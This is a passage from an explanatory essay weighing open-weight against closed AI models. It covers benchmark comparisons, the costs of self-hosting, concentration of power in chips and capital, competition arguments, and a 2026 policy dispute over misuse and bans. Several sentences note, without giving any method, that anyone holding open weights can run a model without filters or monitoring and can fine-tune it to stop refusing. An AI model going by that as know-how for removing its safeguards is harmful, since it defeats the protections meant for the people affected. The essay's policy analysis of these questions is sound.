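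The gap now depends heavily on the task. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a November paper introducing a family of open models, includes a test of finding errors in research papers:

| Model | Weights | Errors found | Serious errors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Closed | 77.4% | 95.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | 54.1% | 83.0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Closed | 53.8% | 80.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Closed | 51.9% | 78.7% |
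| GLM-5.3 | Open | 51.5% | 89.4% |

GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, was about level with three of the closed models and found more of the serious errors than they did. (GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5.1 ran at a medium reasoning setting, which may have lowered their scores.) But GPT-6 Astra was 26 points ahead and found more errors than all six open-weight models combined. These results come from developers of open models, who had no reason to favour a closed one.

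In cybersecurity, open and closed models were much closer. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (October 2026) compared models on several stages of building a system to detect attacks. At every stage, the best open and best closed models scored within 0.04 of each other on a scale that runs to 1, and open models led some stages. The typical closed model was still better than the typical open one at most stages, so a company would have to choose its open model carefully.

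### What it costs to run one's own

Zhou also argued that a company's own model would be cheaper under heavy use. A service charges for each token, while a company that hosts its own model pays roughly the same each month however much it uses it, up to the capacity of its machines. The two cost the same when

break-even tokens per month = fixed monthly cost ÷ service's price per token.

The prices in this example are assumed round numbers. Suppose a suitable server rents for $8,000 a month, and keeping the model running and up to date takes half an engineer's time, which costs another $12,000. One service charges $5 per million tokens for a frontier model, and another charges $0.50 for a small open one.

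| Fixed monthly cost | Break-even against the frontier model | Break-even against the small open model |
|---|---|---|
| Server only, $8,000 | 1.6 billion tokens | 16 billion tokens |
| Server and staff, $20,000 | 4 billion tokens | 40 billion tokens |

At 1,000 tokens per query, 4 billion tokens is 4 million queries a month. Zhou said that Colgate's system had opened its databases to 30,000 employees. Each employee would have to ask about six questions every working day for self-hosting to pay off against the frontier model.

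Retrieval can change the result in Zhou's favour, because a company that rents a model pays for the retrieved documents with every query. If the rented model needs 4,000 tokens per query and the company's own model has learned the material, break-even falls to 1 million queries. A large company could reach that, but the adhesives maker probably couldn't.

Leaving out staff costs would make self-hosting look much cheaper than it is. In her lecture, Zhou warned that companies doing their own fine-tuning often leave processors idle, suffer crashes and see no improvement in the model. Lamini sold software to solve these problems, but a licence for it would also add to the fixed cost.

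The example also assumes a small model. Zhou told Mistral AI that Mistral-7B was one of the base models Lamini's customers used most. Its 7 billion parameters need about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits each, so it fits on a single processor. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and would need 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits each. Running an open model near the frontier therefore has a much larger fixed cost than running a specialised model for a single job. A company can instead pay a cloud provider to host the open model, but then its data goes to a third party again.

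## Concentration of power and the risks of releasing weights

A company can own its model and still depend on a few others for nearly everything else needed to build and run it. Suppose the adhesives maker fine-tunes Llama on its own server. Meta chose to pay for Llama's training and publish the weights, Meta's licence sets the terms of use, and the server probably contains Nvidia chips. So the last step in Zhou's argument, that many company-owned models would mean less dependence on a few laboratories, has to be assessed separately for models, terms of use, chips and capital.

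### Models and the terms attached to them

Open weights affect the concentration of power most at the level of the model itself. The developer of a closed model decides what it costs, who may use it and what it will refuse to do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) points out that anyone who holds the weights can change the model's behaviour instead of accepting one firm's choices. Governments also lose a means of controlling a model when its weights are open. The US Commerce Department had only one company to instruct when it issued its order on Fable 5 in June 2026, as Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) recounts. With an open-weight model, it would have had to find every copy.

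Kapoor and colleagues also expect customised models to fail in more varied ways. They compare the risk of shared failures to Meltdown and Spectre, security flaws that did so much damage because so many computers used Intel and Arm processors. The benefit of customisation is probably smaller than it sounds, because a thousand companies' fine-tuned versions of Llama may all inherit the same weakness from it.

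Lamini ran into the second kind of control, the terms of use, before it launched. A customer could pay OpenAI for 50,000 example answers, but OpenAI's licence restricted their use in building a replacement for its model. That restriction led Lamini to make open models its default. Lamini promised that developers would own the data they generated with these models, though with some loss of quality.

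Open-weight models can also come with restrictive licences. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers struggle to enforce such terms once the weights are released, but the terms still restrict companies that obey the law.

### Chips, and Zhou's work with AMD

Zhou did more to counter concentration in chips than in models. In 2023 Nvidia's H100 processors were in short supply, and Lamini put the wait at 52 weeks. It offered customers AMD processors instead, and revealed that it had been running on more than 100 of them. Tom's Hardware's *AMD-Friendly AI LLM Developer Jokes About Nvidia GPU Shortages* describes a video Zhou posted that September, in which she checks an oven for processors, finds they need another 52 weeks, and takes an AMD one off a grill outside.

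A company that holds a model's weights can choose which chips to run it on, while a company that rents a closed model leaves that choice to the provider. But the company with the weights can choose between Nvidia and AMD chips only if its software works on both. Nvidia's CUDA, the software layer that most AI developers use to program its chips, is proprietary, and AMD's equivalent, ROCm, is open source. CRN's *LLM Startup Embraces AMD GPUs, Says ROCm Has ‘Parity’ With Nvidia’s CUDA* reported Lamini's claim that ROCm had caught up for language models. Lamini ran only on AMD hardware and was selling access to it, so it had a commercial interest in the claim.

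On 6 December 2023 Zhou appeared at AMD's Advancing AI event in San Jose. Three start-ups, Lamini, Databricks and Essential AI, discussed how they were using AMD's new MI300X processor (AMD, 2023). Analytics India Magazine's *Lisa Su Takes AMD’s AI Beyond Just GPUs* places Zhou on stage with Ion Stoica of Databricks and Ashish Vaswani of Essential AI. Their host, the AMD executive Victor Peng, had just contrasted ROCm with Nvidia's proprietary approach. The panel then discussed different forms of AI and how they might develop, according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD Advancing AI Event Live Blog*.

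Zhou spoke more plainly about access a month later, in a post that TechPowerUp quoted: "Everyone should have access to this wizard technology called LLMs." The post was also an advertisement, in which she announced a new machine with eight MI300X processors and invited anyone who was building on open models and short of computing power to get in touch.

She continued on this theme as an AMD vice president. The description of her June 2025 Chain of Thought interview, *AMD's Challenge to NVIDIA*, says she discussed making AMD's software easier to use, bringing in outside contributors, and the value of mixing different kinds of processor. The description's phrase "democratizing access to high-performance AI" is the programme's wording, not a quotation from her. In February 2026 she spoke to Eye on A.I. (2026) about language models that write kernels, the small programs that do the calculations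 on a graphics processor. If models could write good kernels for any chip, Nvidia's customers could switch to other chips more easily. However, the programme's description presents the work as a way to save computing power, not as a challenge to Nvidia.

Zhou's employer, AMD, advertised its 2025 processors as part of an "open AI ecosystem", where "open" refers to software and hardware standards more than to models. A second supplier gives buyers some bargaining power over Nvidia, but it doesn't necessarily weaken the frontier labs, because they buy chips too. Goldman (2025) reported in *Meet the power broker of the AI age* that AMD and OpenAI had announced a partnership worth tens of billions of dollars. AMD's success could therefore make the chip market less concentrated while helping OpenAI stay ahead.

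### Capital, and who gains from openness

Kapoor and colleagues estimate that training Meta's Llama 2 family, which took 3.3 million processor-hours, would have cost about $6 million at early-2024 cloud prices. Meta spared its users that expense by publishing the weights, but it didn't give them the means to train a successor. Kapoor and colleagues thought open models were unlikely to reduce concentration in chips and computing.

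Widder, Whittaker and West (2023) had raised this objection in *Open (For Business)*, four months after Lamini's launch. They observed that even the most open projects usually rent computing power from large technology companies, and that they need steady funding for datasets and documentation. Running a large model for many users is also expensive. They concluded that openness alone doesn't seriously challenge the industry's concentration.

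Widder and colleagues went further and argued that openness can strengthen the company that practises it. Outside developers build tools around its model and improve it without pay, and the company gets to set the standards. It can also invoke openness when it lobbies for lighter regulation. AMD's 2023 event offers a small example of the first effect, though they don't discuss it. Meta praised AMD for making Llama 2 run better on ROCm, which improved the model's performance on hardware that Meta was about to install in its own data centres.

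Building systems that can switch base models, as Zhou advises, partly protects against this sort of lock-in. It does not reduce the dependence on computing power, since a model from Mistral or DeepSeek needs chips just as Llama does.

Widder and colleagues took no position on whether openness is good overall, but they called the fullest kind necessary, though not sufficient, for a level playing field. Their objection does not affect most of Zhou's case, because a firm that wants to keep a formula private, or to avoid losing a model it relies on, can do so even in a concentrated industry.

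### The case that open models keep the market competitive

The best independent defence of the fifth link comes from two academics who advise or work with the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group. Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *AI Is not a Natural Monopoly*, were answering legal scholars who fear that one or a few firms will end up controlling the AI market. A natural monopoly is a market that one firm can serve more cheaply than two. If C is the cost of supplying a quantity, that means

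C(Q₁ + Q₂) < C(Q₁) + C(Q₂).

AI seems to fit this pattern because training a frontier model costs a great deal, while answering one more question costs very little. A second firm would have to pay for the training again.

Goldstein and Salib reply that the second firm can wait. Meta, DeepSeek, the Chinese developer Qwen and others keep releasing open models that would have led the field six months earlier, trained for a fraction of the leader's cost. A frontier lab can't charge a high price for long if something nearly as good will soon be free.

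They trace the low cost of following to two regularities. The first is that a model's error falls only slowly as developers spend more computing power on training, roughly as

error = k × C^(−α),

where C is now the amount of computing power and k and α are constants. Take α = 0.05 as an assumed value. Halving the error would then require about a million times as much computing power, but a follower willing to accept an error 5 percent higher than the leader's could get by with 38 percent of the leader's computing power. The second regularity is that training methods improve. If they cut the computing power needed for a given result threefold each year (also an assumption), waiting six months would bring the follower's bill down to about 22 percent. Against a leader that spent $1 billion, the follower would spend about $220 million. The adhesives maker could never afford that, but several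 large companies could, and competition among suppliers needs only several.

The scholars' other fear is that a popular model will collect more data from its users, improve, and become even more popular. Kapoor and colleagues raised a version of this concern in 2024, noting that developers of open models don't normally see how people use them. Goldstein and Salib think this effect has mattered much less since "reasoning" models arrived in late 2024. Developers now make progress mainly by having a model practise on problems in virtual environments, where software can check the answers.

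Goldstein and Salib deliberately left chips and cloud computing out of their analysis, except to remark that Google's own processors now challenge Nvidia. Those markets worried Widder and colleagues most. Both groups can be right, because open models may hold down the price of AI even while a few companies own the machines that every model runs on.

The industry took up the competition argument in an open letter dated 24 July 2026, published as Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, counted 235 signatory companies and credited Microsoft with organising them. Much of the letter resembles Zhou's posts. The signatories want companies to control their own data, avoid dependence on one provider, and use efficient specialised models for everyday work. They also argue that competition keeps the gains from AI from ending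 up "in a few hands", a point Zhou mostly left unstated.

The letter contains no figures to support this, and many signatories stood to gain. AMD and Nvidia sell chips to anyone who runs a model, and Databricks, Meta and Mistral publish models. Stronger evidence comes from Google and OpenAI, which signed although they depend on selling closed models, as Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) pointed out, and from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who did not sign but agreed that open weights strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". The signatories also asked the government to widen access to computing power for start-ups and researchers, which suggests they did not think free weights were enough.

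### What a developer gives up by releasing weights

Skeptics of open weights worry more about people using a capable model to do harm than about markets. The developer of a closed model trains it to refuse dangerous requests, filters its inputs and outputs, and can watch for suspicious accounts and close them. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the filters or monitoring, and can train it to stop refusing.

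The developer also can't recall a model after releasing its weights. It can stop distributing the model, but existing copies keep working and their owners can pass them on. Meta tried to restrict access to its first LLaMA model in early 2023, and Kapoor and colleagues cite that release to show how hard such limits are to enforce. Advocates of open weights don't dispute this, and the signatories of the July letter acknowledged that modified versions are "difficult to trace or reverse".

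The properties that make open weights dangerous are also the ones Zhou was selling, which is awkward for her case. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of adhesives, but it can also teach it to stop refusing harmful requests. A permanent copy lets a company, or a criminal, keep using a model after its provider withdraws it, as Anthropic had to do with one of its models in June 2026.

Closed models are also vulnerable. Thieves can steal their weights, and Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can weaken a closed model's safeguards by fine-tuning it through the developer's service. But unlike the developer of an open model, a closed model's developer can still respond after it discovers the problem.

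### How much risk an open model adds

Kapoor and colleagues don't deny that people can misuse open models. They argue that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the harm that an open model makes possible beyond what people could already do with web searches, older software or closed models. They propose six steps for assessing it:

1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources.
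2. Establish how large the risk already is without open models.
3. Establish what defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily new defences could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the added risk from open models to be low for the automated search for software flaws. Attackers had used automated tools for decades, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no evidence that attackers had succeeded with open ones. But they judged the added risk to be considerable for fake sexual images of real people. Users were tuning open image models to depict particular people, the models could run on a phone, and victims had already suffered documented harm.

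The paper applied the six steps to seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of the studies incomplete. It added that this doesn't make those studies wrong, only insufficient to show an increase in risk. Several of its 25 authors worked for organisations that publish or host open models, including Meta, EleutherAI and Hugging Face, though its finding on sexual images ran against those organisations' interests.

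The method is sound, but its results go out of date. The judgement about software flaws dates from February 2024, well before any open model approached the abilities of Kimi K3. The choice of baseline also matters a great deal. If each new open model is only slightly more dangerous than the last, every release looks harmless, even when the total increase over several years is large. Kapoor and colleagues themselves acknowledge that the framework doesn't weigh risks against benefits and can't account for dangers that nobody has thought of.

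### The dispute of July 2026

Kimi K3 made this a political question. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026), the Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories accused of stealing American research through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. OpenAI's licence had restricted this in Lamini's case. The industry responded with the July letter, and Willison thought its fear of restrictions was reasonable after what had happened to Fable 5.

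Anthropic was the only frontier lab that declined to sign, and critics accused it of wanting a ban to protect its business. In a statement Anthropic published on 27 July, Amodei replied that the company had never advocated banning open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He argued that banning American businesses from using them would do nothing about misuse, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses.

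Amodei disagreed with the signatories about who benefits from wide access. They had argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers' and that openness lets more people find and fix weaknesses. He thought wide access was at least as likely to favour attackers. In biology, for example, he feared that an attack might need little time while the defence would take years. He wanted tests to settle the matter before release.

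In the October 2026 comparison of models on building attack-detection systems, the best open models were almost level with the best closed ones. This supports the signatories' claim that open models are useful to defenders, but the comparison doesn't measure whether attackers gain more from them than defenders do. A finding that defenders gain more in cybersecurity wouldn't carry over to biology, since a company can often patch software far faster than a country can develop and distribute a vaccine.

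Amodei proposed three measures instead of a ban: keep advanced chips from China, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed. He conceded that the tests would only be effective if they were global, so China would have to take part. That is a serious difficulty, because a single developer outside the system could publish weights for everyone.

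The first two measures would directly affect competition. Amodei says distillation helps Chinese developers get within a few months of the American frontier with far fewer chips. If he is right, the fast followers that Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on are fast partly because they distill the models they are following. Chip controls and a crackdown on distillation would slow them, leaving frontier labs, including Anthropic, with less competition. Amodei wrote that protecting American AI companies had never been his goal, and his opposition to a ban that would have helped Anthropic makes that easier to believe. But the measures would have much the same effect on the market whatever his goal.

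### Zhou and the misuse objection

Zhou appears never to have answered the skeptics on misuse. The objection doesn't come up in Lamini's launch post, her signed posts or the published descriptions of her AMD interviews. She came closest when she discussed "content control" in her mid-2023 post, but that concerned what a company puts into its own model, not what a stranger might do with the same weights. Kapoor and colleagues made the argument from added risk. The signatories of the July letter, including AMD, argued that openness helps defenders, but the letter isn't a statement by Zhou.

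Zhou could have made a fairly good reply, since Lamini's customers often built on Mistral-7B, a small model, and narrow jobs such as sorting documents don't require frontier abilities. The testing that Amodei proposed would exempt less capable models, so much of what Zhou wanted for companies is compatible with what he wanted for safety. Their positions conflict over her larger claim that open models had reached the frontier, because the closer open models are to the frontier, the more a developer risks by publishing their weights.
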